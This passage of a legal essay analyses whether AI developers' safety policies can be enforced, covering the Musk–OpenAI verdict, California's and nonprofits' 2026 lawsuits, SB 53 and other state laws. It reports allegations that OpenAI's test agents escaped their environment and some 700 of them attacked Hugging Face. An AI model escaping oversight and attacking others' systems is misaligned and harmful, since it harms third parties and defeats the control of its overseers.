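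In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's lawsuit was pending. She gave him roughly even chances of showing that his emails and other writings amounted to a contract or a charitable trust.

After a three-week trial in the spring of 2026, the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI considered two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. No contract claim reached the jury. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and the recipient takes on a duty to use it that way. The donor doesn't have to receive anything in return, so Musk no longer had to show that he had made a bargain.

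Musk lost because the jurors found that he had sued too late. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours and did not get past the first question on the verdict form. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his August 2024 claim generally had to concern something he learned of after August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit business in 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or that he at least didn't know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its limits on investors' profits. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it.

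The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had promised Musk anything or whether the company had kept its word. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, therefore overstated the verdict when he told reporters that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". Musk's lawyer plans to appeal, but *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Gonzalez Rogers as saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Even a successful appeal would concern the trust and enrichment claims, so it probably wouldn't settle when an AI company's statements about its mission become a contract.

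Claimants can still learn from the verdict that delay is risky. In California a claimant generally has four years to sue over a broken written promise and two years to sue over an oral one. If a developer skips a promised test in December 2026, a customer would usually have until December 2030 to sue over the written policy, but only until December 2028 to sue over what a salesperson said on the phone. Courts sometimes start the period later if the claimant couldn't have discovered the breach, which would help when the developer hid it. The start of the period is harder to identify when a developer weakens its policy gradually. Someone who watches this happen over nine versions may wait to sue until a change seems intolerable, then learn that the time limit has been running since an earlier one.

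### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face that July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its cover. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

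Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models, while assuring the public that it runs the experiments under strict control and constant oversight. In the weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the complaint, the company ignored or missed signs that they had escaped their test environment. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 such losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27.

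The complaint also alleges that "OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies". In a contract case, OpenAI would immediately object that a company doesn't normally promise outsiders anything in a document it never showed them. But in Bonta's case the internal policies can serve as evidence. If OpenAI told the public that it monitored its tests closely, and its own rules show that it knew it wasn't doing so, the public statement looks misleading, whoever the rules were written for.

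OpenAI has disputed the decision to single it out. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He said OpenAI had responded to the attack by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations.

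Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the practices, give up any profits from them and return money it obtained improperly. He also wants each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, to pay $2,500 for every violation.

That sum depends on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant. If each of ten million Californians who saw a misleading assurance were one violation, it could reach $25 billion. Judges have a lot of freedom in how they count, and they can set a lower figure per violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

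### The nonprofits' lawsuit against five developers

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits filed a case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose chief executive is Musk. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by their lawyers Platkin, Harrow and Whitmer, relies only on that law.

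In it, the nonprofits quote the companies' warnings and argue that they are true, whereas Bonta's complaint quotes the companies' reassurances and argues that they were misleading. After listing the dangers the companies have described, the nonprofits write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning in its revised prospectus that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

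The companies' warnings would not support a contract claim, because a warning is not a promise. They may help show that the companies knew about the risks they were taking. But if a company's frankest statements about danger become the main evidence against it, its lawyers will want fewer of them, much as employers' lawyers wanted disclaimers after the handbook cases.

In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to forbid the companies to develop or deploy any system more capable than the most advanced ones they had on November 12, 2026. They also want to stop AI systems from independently carrying out or directing research into more capable AI. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but thinks the case for this order is much harder to make. That seems right, because a judge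 would have to decide what "more capable" means for systems that improve at some tasks and not others, and might well conclude, as Edwards did in the steel mill case, that the decision belongs to legislators.

The order the nonprofits want would also go far beyond anything the companies have promised. Even Anthropic's old commitment to pause applied only while its safeguards were inadequate, and it had an exception for competitors. Someone suing on a promise can ask only for what was promised, so a court could not have granted this order under contract law.

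The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

### Why they chose unfair competition over contract

Attorney General Bonta could probably never have won a contract claim, because OpenAI didn't address its assurances about testing to the state of California and the state gave nothing in return for them. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he only has to show that a business practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. He doesn't need to show that anyone read the statement and acted on it, and he can seek penalties even if nobody lost money.

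The same law is harder for private plaintiffs to use. They must have lost money or property because of the practice, a requirement California's voters added in 2004, and they can't recover damages, only restitution and court orders. The four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms that the companies' models could cause. They have a good precedent in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue a health insurer because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy instead of working on other projects. Time spent preparing the lawsuit itself doesn't count.

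So the nonprofits can sue based on the staff time they spent, even if they never bought anything or relied on a promise. A member of the public who merely disapproves of a release still can't sue, because they haven't lost anything.

The Unfair Competition Law is a poor substitute for a contract claim if the claimant wants compensation. The hospital group paid much of its wasted $300,000 to its own staff and contractors. Restitution would return only what the developer received, so the group would still need its promissory estoppel claim to recover the rest.

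### Other lawsuits and a pledge that came back as evidence

Eight states sued OpenAI separately on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states accuse OpenAI of maintaining a façade of safety, citing as one example its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research.

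This is presumably the Superalignment pledge of 20 percent. Unlike a researcher who joined that team, the states don't have to prove whom OpenAI made the promise to or that the pledge's four-year period has ended, because they allege that the pledge was part of a pattern that misled parents and other users. Their case would be weaker if OpenAI intended to keep the pledge when it made it.

Florida had already sued in June. The state's claims include gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Private plaintiffs have mostly relied on similar theories. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists claims of product liability, negligence, unfair competition and negligent undertaking.

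Of these, negligent undertaking is the closest to a claim on a safety policy. Someone who takes on a task that protects other people and does it carelessly can be liable for physical harm if the carelessness increased the danger or if people relied on the task being done. A person injured by an AI model could use the developer's safety policy to show what the developer had taken on. Unlike a promisee, that person might win without having read the policy if the developer's poor testing made the model more dangerous.

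The factory workers tried this argument against Wal-Mart and lost because the court found that Wal-Mart hadn't undertaken anything. An AI developer that has started a testing program would have more trouble using that defense, but it could still argue that a bad test leaves the public no worse off than no test.

As of early December 2026, no reported lawsuit appears to claim that a developer breached a contract by violating its published safety policy. This is weak evidence about the law, since a sound claim can be worth too little to bring. But lawyers who had read the policies closely, and who had a strong incentive to use any claim that would work, chose other claims.

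### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses the weakness of voluntary policies by making compliance mandatory. It applies mainly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish it on their websites, and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

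The developer has to cover a list of subjects, such as how it sets danger thresholds, how it decides whether its safeguards are good enough for a release, and how it protects model weights. But the legislature let developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, so a developer can satisfy the law with either a cautious framework or a loose one, and is then bound by what it wrote.

The developer can also change the framework. It must review the text every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and its reasons. The law therefore gives the public roughly the limited promise that a claimant might have hoped to find in Anthropic's amendment procedure, which is that the company will follow each version until it adopts another. A developer can still lower its standards just before a difficult release if it publicly explains why. Because it has 30 days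 to publish the change, an outdated version may also stay on its website for a few weeks, and a customer who relied on that version during that time might have a better claim under promissory estoppel than the state has under SB 53.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the rule covers, and much less for OpenAI or Google. A developer might rationally pay it to avoid a three-month delay. It may worry more about the embarrassment of a public finding that it broke the law, and about how other claimants could use that finding.

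SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception doesn't cover a failure to comply with the framework, so a developer that honestly misread its own rules could still owe a penalty.

In the first public dispute over SB 53, in February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which had reached the "High" level in cybersecurity, without the safeguards its framework required against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading of its framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". In a contract case, a California court that can't resolve an ambiguity any other way reads it against the party that wrote the text. It is less clear that a court would do so when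 the state seeks a penalty, because judges are usually reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule. Developers therefore have some reason to keep their frameworks vague under both SB 53 and contract law.

It is uncertain whether anyone besides the attorney general can sue over a violation. SB 53 doesn't give customers or the public a right to sue. But the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, and the California Supreme Court held in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) that a private plaintiff can use it to sue over violations of a statute that has no private right of action. A customer who lost money could try the same approach with SB 53. The developer would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general alone. The customer could answer that the legislature restricted only who may collect the penalty. That is a fair reading of the text, but no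 court has yet adopted it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same general model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed while milder ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York or Illinois includes that requirement.

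| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required, with yearly audits from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

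New York will give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the state enforces the law, and private parties cannot sue under it.

For anyone who wants to enforce a framework, the most important difference between these laws may be how they treat outside evaluation. Legislators in both California and New York considered requiring it but dropped the requirement. Without outside evaluation, an attorney general mostly depends on the developer's own reports, investigations like Bonta's and staff who come forward. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In Illinois, auditors will be able to check whether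 a developer followed its framework before anyone has to sue.

### Staff who report a violation

SB 53 gives some employees a protection that they would otherwise have to look for in a company's whistleblowing policy. A developer may not punish staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The staff must have good reason to believe that the developer is creating a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or is violating SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

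In the earlier example, an Anthropic employee reports a skipped evaluation on Monday and is fired on Friday. That employee would no longer have to argue about unilateral contracts and signed at-will letters. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway.

These provisions don't cover an engineer whose work has nothing to do with those risks. But SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its framework, so that engineer can probably use California's general whistleblower statute, which protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. Before 2026, an employee who reported that a company had broken its own voluntary policy was often not reporting anything illegal.

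New York's law doesn't include whistleblower provisions, though a general state statute protects people who report illegal conduct. None of these laws lets an employee force a developer to run an evaluation it skipped.

### Does a duty to publish weaken the promise?

A developer sued for breach of contract over its framework can now argue that it published the text because California required it, not to promise its customers anything. Courts have accepted similar arguments. Federal law requires hospitals to give patients a notice about the privacy of their records, and some federal courts have rejected patients' contract claims based on these notices, partly because the hospitals were only stating what the law already required of them. The Michigan judges reasoned similarly about General Motors, which had to talk about jobs to qualify for its tax break.

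The argument is much weaker for an AI framework than for a hospital's notice. Health-privacy law dictates most of what the hospital must say, whereas SB 53 mainly dictates which subjects a framework must cover. If a developer writes that outside experts will test every version before release, it has chosen to go beyond the law, which makes outside testing optional, and may have done so to win customers.

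A legal duty to comply also makes it more reasonable to rely on the text. Before SB 53, a developer could argue that a buyer was foolish to depend on a voluntary document. That argument is hard to make when ignoring the framework would break the law. The statute probably has little effect on whether a sentence counts as a promise but gives some help to a claimant who has already identified a promise and needs to show reasonable reliance.

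Developers can limit that help by keeping two documents. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework separately from its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has a compliance framework for California's law in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies have ordinary reasons to do this, since the laws cover particular risks and their own policies cover others. But a company could put the minimum in the document that the state enforces and keep its more ambitious language in the one it calls voluntary. The voluntary document would then look even less binding, and a state that wanted to act on it might have to prove deception.

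Contract law could become more important if Congress overrides the state laws, because a contract claim can survive a federal law that blocks state regulation. The Trump administration set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 it recommended that Congress replace the ones it considers burdensome with a national framework. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), members of a frequent-flyer program sued the airline for restricting the use of miles they had already earned. A federal law barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, and the US Supreme Court held that this law blocked the members' claim under Illinois's consumer-fraud statute. The Court let their contract claim continue, because a court that enforces an airline's own promise isn't imposing the state's policy on it.

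A federal AI law with similar wording might end enforcement of SB 53, and perhaps lawsuits like Bonta's, but still let customers sue on a promise. Congress could also write a broader law that blocks customers' claims.
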